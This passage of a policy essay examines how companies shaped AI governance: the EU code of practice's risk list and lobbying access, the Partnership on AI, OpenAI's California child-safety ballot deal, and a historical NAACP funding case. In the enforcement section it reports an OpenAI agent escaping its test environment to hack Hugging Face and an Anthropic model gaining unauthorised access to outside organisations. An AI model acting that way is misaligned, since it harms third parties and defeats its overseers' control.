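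Publications show that work continues, but not how much of it there is. The most useful missing evidence is each institute's budget and staff time by topic, before and after its renaming. The British institute could have doubled its staff on fraud, halved its staff on loss of control, and still published both of its 2026 studies. For CAISI, it would also help to know whether it tests models for loss of control at all and what happens when it finds a problem, since a government can keep such results private. A record of which delegations raised severe risks at the Dialogue would show whether the subject dropped out because few countries cared about it or because those that did were scattered among 163.

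## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

About a thousand participants helped prepare the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025. The final text requires the most advanced developers to assess four risks, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The chairs who wrote it listed discrimination alongside these risks in the first two drafts but removed it in the third. This time, most complaints about displacement came from groups that defend fundamental rights.

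### What the code is for

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 55 covers the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Their developers must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The code provides details on how to do this, which the Act omits. Signing is voluntary, but the law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out that developers that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply.

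The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for the most advanced. The safety chapter's drafters assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. That impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Protecting fundamental rights is also among the Act's purposes in Article 1. If a concern deserves protection because it was there from the start, the rights groups had at least as good a claim as anyone.

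The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, chose thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical mitigation. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, which was responsible for the list of risks. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), there were 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

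The thousand participants could comment on the text but could not veto it, which makes the process very different from negotiating a summit declaration. The chairs decided what to change, and the Commission and a board of member states then had to approve the result.

### Four drafts of one list

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published that December, listed five, because the chairs merged automated AI research into loss of control. The third draft and the final text list four.

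| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
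| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Consider as appropriate | Must consider |
| Privacy | May consider | Must consider | Consider as appropriate | Must consider |

Manipulation stayed on the list of risks, but its definition narrowed. The first draft covered large-scale disinformation and loss of trust in the media. The final version covers strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or powerful decision-makers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, a September 2025 paper, calls the outcome a compromise but finds that the four risks are largely traditional AI safety concerns and that fundamental rights barely appear among them.

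An example shows the difference between "mandatory" and "must consider". Suppose a company's new model marks down job applications from women. Under the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company must draw on non-discrimination as an example when it compiles its first list of possible risks. It then asks whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. If older and weaker models show the same bias, the company can conclude that this is not a systemic risk and stop assessing it.

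The provider has no such choice about biological weapons. It must write scenarios of how its model could contribute to an attack, test the model, and define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk.

The final text is still better for the rights groups than the third draft, which mentioned discrimination and privacy only as "other types of risks for potential consideration". Companies must also report serious incidents that infringe EU laws protecting fundamental rights within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament,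 thought the final code had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, while the companies had won important concessions.

### Who got into the room

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that track corporate lobbying, published an investigation based on insider interviews and leaked lobby papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes special workshops where model developers met the chairs. Fifteen of the reported invitees, nearly half, were American companies. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources said they never received the promised minutes.

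Those organisations took part in large online meetings instead. They submitted questions in advance, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, so they could respond only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process.

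Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered the developers. They did, but the investigators' point was about access. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain regarded the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. The companies also knew best which tests were feasible, and a voluntary code would have been worth little without their signatures.

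The investigators also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. One of them, Wavestone, received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024 while working on the code. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be a political problem. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June. Later that month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting came to an end.

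Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the Commission had not answered the investigators' questions by the time they published, and that they were still complaining of its silence in June. When the final code appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that stakeholders had co-designed it and that it suited their needs (AI Data & Analytics Network, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The chairs had openly listed the developers' workshops in the third draft and said that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. In these statements, neither Virkkunen nor the chairs explained why the other participants did not get the minutes.

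The chairs explained that they considered the risks they had removed serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, dealt with them better. This reasoning has some merit, since an employer that screens applicants with AI knows how it uses the model, and the developer may not. But a flaw in the model can reach every product built on it. The chairs had made this argument themselves in their second draft, warning that a model could pass illegal discrimination on to "many downstream systems".

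In March 2025, rights groups wrote to Virkkunen to protest that the third draft had made measures on fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images merely voluntary (CDT, *Civil society’s urgent warning*, 2025). Benifei and other members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also wrote to her, expressing "grave concern" (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025). The text on rights became firmer after these letters, though discrimination did not return to the mandatory list.

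### Why the catastrophic risks stayed

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to deal with systemic risks, so the code's drafters could not drop the whole subject the way the hosts of a summit can. That protection applied equally to discrimination, because the Commission's explanation of the Act, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), gives chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as examples of systemic risk.

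The condition that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities does favour catastrophic risks over discrimination, since even a weak model can discriminate. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) calls the chairs' use of this condition a narrow interpretation. But the definition was the same in November 2024, when the chairs put discrimination on the list. The Act allowed them to remove it but did not require them to.

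Perhaps the catastrophic risks are in the code because the chairs wanted them there. Bengio's views on these risks are well known, and another of the thirteen chairs, Markus Anderljung, co-wrote the account of Bletchley's origins cited earlier. The chairs wrote every draft, and the severe risks appear in all of them. But chairs who cared only about catastrophe probably wouldn't have listed discrimination twice. Because the drafters stayed the same, the agenda-setter model can't be tested here by comparing texts from different drafters.

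The companies' preferences better explain why the chairs moved discrimination to the optional risks. Google and Microsoft both asked for this change, in identical wording, and the chairs made it in the next draft. This is the strongest evidence of influence in the case, though it doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change, since the chairs gave a reason of their own.

The companies' views on the risks that stayed are less clear. Many had promised at Seoul to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, so they had already agreed to much of what a mandatory list of such risks required. The investigators' source on AI governance said that companies resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but far less than they resisted the rules on copyright. The chairs made concessions on copyright, for example by replacing a duty of "due diligence" on third-party datasets with "reasonable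 efforts to obtain adequate information".

The chairs also lightened some of the safety duties. The second draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions. From the third draft onwards, they need to publish only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate a risk. The chairs also replaced fixed six-monthly re-evaluations with more flexible triggers. Catastrophic risk stayed on the list, but comparing the lists alone would overstate how well it did.

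There is little sign that lobbying by safety groups kept the severe risks in the code. Those risks were already in the first draft, which came after the opening consultation but before anyone had commented on a draft. In the third draft, the chairs changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because stakeholders found that term clearer, but they didn't say which stakeholders. The safety groups were also not simply the rights groups' rivals. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told the investigators that the Commission was disproportionately benefiting the big technology companies.

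Most likely, the Act guaranteed a list of risks, the chairs put the severe ones on it, and the companies focused most of their effort on copyright and discrimination. The companies' submissions on loss of control would help test this. If several companies asked to remove loss of control from the list and the chairs refused, the chairs deserve much of the credit. If none asked, it may have stayed because accepting it demanded little of the companies.

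### Signatures and enforcement

The day after the code was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not yet decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. By August 2025 Amazon, Google and Microsoft had signed (EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*), as had OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach, which suggests that at least one company found the provisions on catastrophic risks easier to accept than those on copyright.

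The European Commission promised to treat signatories that fell short of the code in the first year as acting in good faith. That year ended on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

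In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report, the requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act.

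Both incidents involve cyber offence and loss of control, so the first public test of the Act's rules on advanced models concerns risks on the mandatory list. The incidents may also show a gap in the law. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. Signatories of the code have agreed to manage risks during development as well, but the fines are for breaking the Act.

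The chairs had a different worry, that enforcement would be spread across too many models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. Only a handful of models exceeded that figure when the Act passed, but the chairs cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. They asked the Commission to keep the strictest duties for the most advanced models and to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. A unit of that size would have ten people per model if it supervised 10 models, but only one person for every three models if it supervised 300, and the most dangerous ones could easily get less attention than they do now.

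## AI companies as partners in AI coalitions

When the EU wrote its code of practice, AI companies had better access than other participants to the people drafting it. Some coalitions go further and make the companies members or joint authors. AI companies have been members of the Partnership on AI since 2016, and in 2026 OpenAI became a joint sponsor of a California measure to regulate its own product.

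### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016 as a non-profit that would develop good practice in AI. They promised to provide money and research, and to give its board equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members. Safety-critical AI was one of several themes in its early programme, along with fairness and the effects of AI on jobs. Because catastrophic risk was not its founding concern, the Partnership can't be a case of that concern being diluted, and is a better test of whether outside groups can change companies by joining coalitions with them.

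By 2020 the Partnership on AI had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020). One was Access Now, an international digital rights organisation that had joined about a year earlier. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, Access Now said it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights, and insisted that ethical principles needed binding rules behind them. Such rules were always going to be hard to get from a voluntary body.

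Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. In its letter to the Partnership's leaders, it complained of an "increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that allows mass surveillance, and saw no prospect of the Partnership supporting one.

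Members of the Partnership on AI disagreed widely about facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported bans. The Partnership published an educational guide to facial recognition and took no position on whether anyone should use it.

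Terah Lyons, executive director of the Partnership on AI, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years. As evidence of progress, she said Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection challenge. She also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but would not name them. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most effect.

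The Partnership did take positions on other issues, opposing the use of algorithms to decide which defendants to hold before trial and asking governments to create special visas for AI researchers. Neither position seems to have threatened an important product of its largest members. By Lyons's own account, the Partnership had produced no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies, though it had started an initiative on sharing AI's economic gains.

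This looks like the kind of power Bachrach and Baratz described, which keeps awkward subjects from coming to a decision. But a body that seeks consensus between sellers of a technology and campaigners against it would probably have stayed silent even if the companies had done nothing to block a position. The Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had blocked a position or the members had simply failed to agree. The non-profits made up more than half the members but still did not get a position on facial recognition.

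The Partnership now works on subjects closer to catastrophic risk. At the New Delhi summit it held an event on monitoring AI agents, with speakers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and the government of Singapore, and released two reports on AI assurance (ways of checking that a system does what its developer claims). The Partnership also promised, in *Building Momentum*, to track what happens to the commitments made at each AI summit.

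Someone should track whether companies keep their commitments, given what happened to the thresholds promised at Seoul, but some of the companies that made those commitments are also members of the Partnership. The Midas Project could give six companies an F without asking any of them. If the Partnership publishes a tracker that names the companies that have fallen short, including its own members, that would be good evidence against Access Now's view of it.

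### The California ballot measure

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, agreed to sponsor a single measure for California's November ballot. The measure dealt with child safety, so the case can show how a company becomes a partner in regulating itself, but not how such a partnership affects catastrophic risk.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media were opponents before they became partners. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots that Common Sense had co-sponsored and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense blamed tech industry lobbying in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*. On 22 October its founder, James Steyer, filed a ballot initiative that reused much of the vetoed bill, according to MultiState's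 *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*.

Steyer's draft would have banned companies from giving children AI products that posed an "unacceptable risk", including certain companion chatbots, which simulate human relationships. The official summary, the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products*, also lists risk labels, new penalties in lawsuits over actual harm to children, and a ban on smartphones at school.

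OpenAI filed its own initiative in December. CalMatters (2026) reported that it largely repeated a law Newsom had already signed, including a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and a reminder every three hours that users are talking to an AI. But it could have cancelled the stricter initiative, because each contained a clause under which the one with more "yes" votes would win.

OpenAI's rival filing left Common Sense with a worse fallback, as a crumbling bridge does for the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Without a deal, Common Sense would have to campaign against a rich company, and in 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms had spent $200 million to win a California initiative on gig work. Steyer said he wanted to avoid confusing voters with competing measures. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company benefited from Common Sense's credibility with parents and lawmakers, and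 that trust was important for the "societal license to be able to operate".

Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it had written the merged text, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*, but the text was filed as an amendment to what was apparently OpenAI's initiative. The reason may be procedural, since the state had already cleared Common Sense's own draft for signatures, and the file number doesn't indicate who chose the wording.

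The California Attorney General's summary of the merged measure, *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots*, allows a comparison of the two texts. The table adds the law that California eventually passed, as described in the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

| | Common Sense's draft, October 2025 | Merged measure, January 2026 | Law, September 2026 |
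|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest companion chatbots | Banned for children | Allowed, with limits on content | Allowed, with liability for harmful outputs |
| Enforcement | New penalties in lawsuits over harm to children | Attorney general | Attorney general, and families can sue over several kinds of violation |
| Independent audits | Not in the official summary | Every year | Required |
| Sale of children's data | Only with consent, up to age 18 | Only with parental consent | Protections beyond the state's general privacy law |

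The ban and the penalties in lawsuits, two of the provisions that disappeared in January, would have been expensive for OpenAI, which was then facing several suits over suicides and delusions linked to ChatGPT. The school smartphone ban also disappeared, with no obvious benefit to OpenAI, so some of the cuts may have been routine editing. OpenAI also made concessions from its own December draft, accepting audits, age checks and a ban on advertising aimed at children. Somebody who expected Common Sense to lose at the polls could reasonably call the deal a success.

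Two other child-safety groups, CITED and Tech Oversight California, objected in a letter to lawmakers that the ballot measure protected children only from narrowly defined "severe harms", which left out emotional distress. CITED's John Bennett told reporters that he was first alarmed by the process, because Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates who had been working together on the subject, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

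Bennett also suspected that OpenAI wanted the measure because it would be hard to change. CalMatters had described it as an amendment to the state constitution. The version that went forward was an ordinary statute, but lawmakers would still have needed a two-thirds vote to amend it. Hovi and Sprinz's point about unanimity applies here too, because a rule that is hard to change protects those who favor it, and companies may favor a weak rule.

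California cleared the measure for signature gathering on 10 February (California Secretary of State, *Proposed Initiative has Entered Circulation*, 2026). Two days later the advocacy groups Fairplay (2026) and Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with it. They warned that they would also fight any bill that copied the measure. In March a wider coalition wrote in a letter to OpenAI that "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," and asked it to withdraw the measure completely (extracts published by the privacy group EPIC, 2026).

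The sponsors moved their effort to the legislature, and OpenAI paid for it. The company pledged $10 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. It was the only funder of a new group, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. The group asked child-safety organisations to endorse its policy priorities, and some of them did not know OpenAI was behind it. At least two left when they found out. The leader of one non-profit described "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

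Hall and Deardorff's subsidy model assumes that allies know who is helping them. An organisation that doesn't know can't decide whether to accept the help, and lawmakers who see its name on a list of supporters can't take that help into account. The priorities were fairly uncontroversial, so the groups may not have endorsed anything they disagreed with. But they lent the company their reputations, which Lehane had said it needed.

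### From the ballot to the legislature

In September 2026 Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025 after consulting ChatGPT. As the table shows, the law restored a right for families to sue but not the ban on the riskiest chatbots. By September, therefore, California politics allowed better terms than those Common Sense had accepted in January.

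The January deal may still have been useful. The governor had vetoed a similar bill less than a year before, and the prospect of a popular vote may have made the industry more willing to negotiate. In April, in *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as it stood but welcomed the subject's return to the legislature, where "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table". Critics of the ballot measure wanted a similar process.

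The companies kept their influence there. OpenAI worked with the bill's three authors, and its spokesperson told Fortune that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because the company does not allow users under 18. Unlike in January, lawmakers controlled the text, and families and other advocates also took part in the discussions.

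According to CalMatters, another California initiative would have let a state commission slow or stop the development of AI models if its members suspected a catastrophic risk. A deal between OpenAI and that initiative's sponsors would have been a much closer test of agenda capture.

### How experts think companies influence policy

Common Sense's experience is a single case. Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for wider patterns in 2024 by interviewing 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. The experts worried that capture would lead to no regulation, to weak regulation, or to regulation that over-emphasised some goals at the expense of others. The last of these is close to agenda capture as defined here. These are the channels they named most often:

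| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Roughly what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influencing which problems policymakers take up |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying for or against particular rules |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research, for example by funding it |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what policymakers find out |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious firms |
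| Media capture | 7 | Shaping what the press reports |

OpenAI's part in California involved at least the first two. The ranking is only rough, though. With 17 interviews, each person counts for about 6 percentage points, so a single expert accounts for the gap between academic capture and information management. The figures also measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it changes policy. A private conversation with an official might matter more than a public campaign but go unmentioned because few people know about it. Experts who read the same news and attend the same meetings can also make the same mistake.

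To test whether a channel works, researchers would at least need to compare texts from before and after companies intervened, as investigators did with the EU code.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how capture can begin without any pressure from companies. Policymakers know that they don't understand the technology, so they ask the people who do, most of whom work for the dominant firms. The article also warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may adopt rules that serve those same firms.

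### The case for including companies

Much of what outsiders know about AI products comes from the companies. When the coalition led by child-safety groups attacked OpenAI in March, one of its strongest facts was OpenAI's own disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. The company also supplies flattering figures. In *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), its letter to the governor supporting Adam's Law, OpenAI said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. Outsiders cannot check either number without access to the data.

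The argument for including companies is stronger for catastrophic risk. A government that wants to test before release whether a model can help someone make biological weapons needs the developer to provide the model, and only the developer can build a shutdown mechanism into its training runs. An agreement written without companies might require tests that don't work, or omit a danger that only their researchers have seen. Companies may also be more willing to follow rules they helped write. The promises made at Seoul offer limited support for this, since companies kept theirs better than governments did.

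Access Now would answer that companies can supply information and carry out rules without having a veto over their content. Governments can require disclosure, take testimony and send in auditors. California took a similar approach with SB 53, its frontier AI law. The Carnegie Endowment traces the law to an independent report that the state commissioned from scholars. The companies then debated the bill in public along with everyone else.

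Compulsory disclosure works best when officials already know what to ask for. With frontier models they often don't, and a company treated as a partner may volunteer a worrying result that no form would have covered. It may also have more reason to do so than OpenAI had in California, because a catastrophe would harm its own staff and shareholders, whereas a company facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths gains directly from limits on its liability. But a company that delays a model bears the full cost and shares the benefit with everyone, so even one that sincerely fears catastrophe has a reason to prefer rules that let it decide the timing.

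## The NAACP and the Garland Fund

The best-documented claim that a funder changed a movement's priorities comes from the American civil rights movement. For its first two decades, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) worked mainly against lynching and other mob violence. By the mid-1930s, its main legal campaign was about schools. That campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court ruled that states could not segregate public schools by race.

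In the usual account, a left-wing foundation called the Garland Fund worked with the NAACP to bring this about. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Philanthropy Captures Social Movements*, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis says she likes that story but thinks it is wrong. She argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that the Fund used its money to turn the NAACP away from fighting racial violence. The legal historian John Fabian Witt, author of *The Radical Fund* (2025), has studied many of the same papers and disagrees with her.

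### The campaign against lynching

Black and white reformers founded the NAACP in 1909 in response to white violence. Roy Nash, its secretary, said in 1916 that all the Black American wanted was "a chance to live without a rope around his neck". The NAACP's leaders reasoned that the rights to vote, work and choose where to live were of little use to people a mob could kill.

The NAACP began a national campaign against lynching that year. Its leaders believed that most white Americans knew very little about the subject, so they investigated lynchings and publicised them, partly through *The Crisis*, the NAACP magazine that W. E. B. Du Bois edited. From 1921 they lobbied for the Dyer bill, which would have made lynching a federal crime. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority, but it failed in the Senate.

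The NAACP had more success with presidents and judges. Woodrow Wilson and Warren Harding both publicly condemned lynching after it pressed them to. In *Moore v. Dempsey* (1923), the Supreme Court sided with Black men whom an Arkansas court had sentenced to death, and held that a trial dominated by a mob was unfair.

To measure how much each issue mattered to the NAACP, Francis read more than 300 sets of its board minutes from 1911 to 1940 and recorded how often the directors discussed violence, labour, education and voting. They discussed violence most in every year up to 1931, and rarely mentioned education in the mid-1920s.

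### Charles Garland's money

Charles Garland inherited about $1 million as a young man and at first refused it because he objected to private property. Roger Baldwin, who founded the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept the money and let a board of radicals and reformers give it away. The American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund, started work in 1922. It spent most of its money on causes such as left-wing publishing, workers' education and strike relief. Its only Black director was James Weldon Johnson, who also ran the NAACP as its secretary.

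Garland told the directors not to use grants to control the recipients' policies, and for some years they only responded to applications. Their first grants to the NAACP, totalling $3,365.50, paid for newspaper advertisements supporting the Dyer bill. In 1925 the NAACP asked for help defending Ossian Sweet, a Black doctor in Detroit. Prosecutors had charged him with murder after a member of a white mob died during an attack on his new home. According to Tushnet's 1987 history, *The NAACP's Legal Strategy against Segregated Education, 1925-1950*, the Fund gave $5,000 for legal defence and promised up to $15,000 more if other donors matched it. The NAACP raised its share within seven weeks.

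Another $5,000 paid for studies of southern school spending, which Du Bois published in *The Crisis* between 1926 and 1928. Georgia, for example, spent $36.29 a year on each white pupil and $4.59 on each Black one.

### How the plan narrowed

In May 1929 the Fund's directors agreed to stop taking applications and to consider only projects sponsored by a director or a committee. The treasurer, the lawyer Morris Ernst, had complained that the directors had no clear purpose and rarely felt enthusiastic about what they funded. Johnson, Ernst and the critic Lewis Gannett made up the committee responsible for civil rights.

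Francis's sources show how the plans changed, starting with a report that Johnson wrote for the Fund in 1924.

| Date | Subjects in the plan | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 1924, Johnson's report | Publicity against lynching, legal defence, Black industrial workers, Black farmers, fair school funding | No total |
| October 1929, committee proposal | Schools, voting, railways and juries, with $10,000 for lynching | $294,000 to $314,000 |
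| May 1930, approved plan | Schools, railways, juries and housing | $100,000 |
| 1933, revised plan | Schools and transport | $10,000, with perhaps $10,000 more |
| October 1934, NAACP's lawyer | Schools | The same $10,000 |

Lynching was first on Johnson's list and school funding was last. Five years later, lynching was the smallest item in the budget, at about 3% of the total, and by 1930 the budget no longer included it.

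The letters from early 1930 are Francis's best evidence. Some directors thought the proposal had too little to do with labour, so Johnson asked the NAACP's Walter White what the organisation was doing for Black workers. White put *Moore v. Dempsey* at the top of his list and left out education, which Francis interprets as a protest. In March, Ernst scolded White for being slow with cost estimates for the cheaper plan. White answered that he had already supplied them, and that if Ernst would say exactly what he wanted, "I will give you what you want." Johnson privately advised White that Ernst seemed to favour the "legalistic" plans, "but you ought to make ours". When White finally sent a draft that followed Ernst's suggestions, he wrote that he had "no pride of authorship".

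The 19-page plan that reached the directors mentioned the campaign against violence only twice, briefly. They approved it by six votes to five. A joint committee, with three members from the Fund and two from the NAACP, then oversaw the money.

### Francis's concept of movement capture

Francis calls this "movement capture", meaning that private funders use their money to pressure a civil rights organisation and influence its decisions. She adapts the idea from regulatory capture. A funder can tie its money to a new goal or raise one of the organisation's existing goals above the others. She expects capture to be most likely when an organisation is young or short of money and has few other donors.

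In 1923 the NAACP's leaders wanted a legal defence fund of at least $25,000, but a year later it held only $1,068. Before the Garland Fund's money arrived, no foundation had given to the NAACP and no individual had given as much as $1,000. This resource asymmetry made an offer of $100,000 very hard to refuse. After May 1929 the Garland Fund also had drafting control, since its own committee wrote the proposals. White and Johnson could delay or complain, but they had no comparable donor to turn to if they refused the plan.

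Francis thinks well-meaning white reformers can unintentionally reproduce racial domination, in this case by assuming they could design a better programme than the Black leaders they funded. She also says the NAACP never stopped fighting lynching. It kept lobbying Congress in the 1930s, but no longer ran a campaign aimed at Congress, the president and the courts together.

Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. When White told Johnson in March 1930 that suitable cases were ready, the two he named were about Black citizens' right to vote in primary elections. He was irritated with Ernst, but the letter doesn't show that he was holding out for money to fight lynching. Francis also says that the Fund had long preferred labour and education. But the directors usually used "education" to mean workers' colleges and political publicity, and they recorded their first grant against lynching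 as money for an "educational campaign". Few of them had shown much interest in lawsuits over public schools.

The minutes show when the board's attention shifted, but not why. A board that has just accepted a large grant for school cases will naturally spend more of its meetings on schools, whether it welcomed the grant or resented it.

### The NAACP's own reasons

The NAACP's leaders had reasons of their own for going to court. Their annual report for 1926 praised legal victories as definite gains that they could build on, and as inexpensive because leading lawyers worked for little or nothing. They also trusted federal judges more than politicians. The Senate's rejection of the Dyer bill must have strengthened that view, since lawsuits didn't depend on southern senators' votes. But these reasons don't explain a focus on schools, because lawsuits could also address mob violence, as *Moore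 v. Dempsey* had.

The case for schools came partly from Du Bois. In 1924 he applied for the money to study them, and after his series ended he wrote in *The Crisis* that the NAACP should next seek justice for Black children in the schools, through the courts if necessary. Tushnet treats this as part of the background to the Fund's plan. Francis replies that Du Bois championed many causes and was losing influence within the NAACP, and that the Fund's directors angered Du Bois by cutting *The Crisis* out of the 1930 grant.

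Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, recounts the argument that Johnson, White and Ernst made to the Fund. Most unions in the American Federation of Labor shut out Black workers, and employers could use those workers to break strikes. The Fund had spent years supporting unions with little success, and giving them more money before dealing with race would be "like pouring money down a sink". Better schools would strengthen Black workers' position, and a successful lawsuit would make southern states pay for the schools, so a fairly small grant could redirect a great deal of tax money.

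*The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (Adams, 2025) quotes a further reason from Witt's book. Johnson and White told the directors that Black workers did not dare to organise, and that money alone could not change this. They wanted a legal campaign that would create an atmosphere for "bold, aggressive action". Witt adds in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (2025) that Black leaders deliberately linked their cause to the interests of white workers, because they needed allies in a country that was nearly 90% white.

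The Fund's divisions are also hard to reconcile with a simple account of capture. Witt's *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (2025) explains that Communist directors and their sympathisers, including Baldwin, voted against the NAACP grant. They wanted to support groups that campaigned for Black self-determination in the South. Johnson, who ran the NAACP, and Ernst, who sat on its legal committee, were two of the three members of the committee that wrote the proposal. Witt therefore argued at first that the NAACP had captured the Fund, but he now prefers to say that the two changed each other.

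### Where the accounts differ

Much of the quarrel is about how to interpret agreed facts, but a few facts are also disputed. A minor one is when the Dyer advertisements were funded. Tushnet says 1925, while Francis dates the votes on the money to October 1922 and January 1923. Francis is probably right, because the sums match and the bill was before Congress in 1922.

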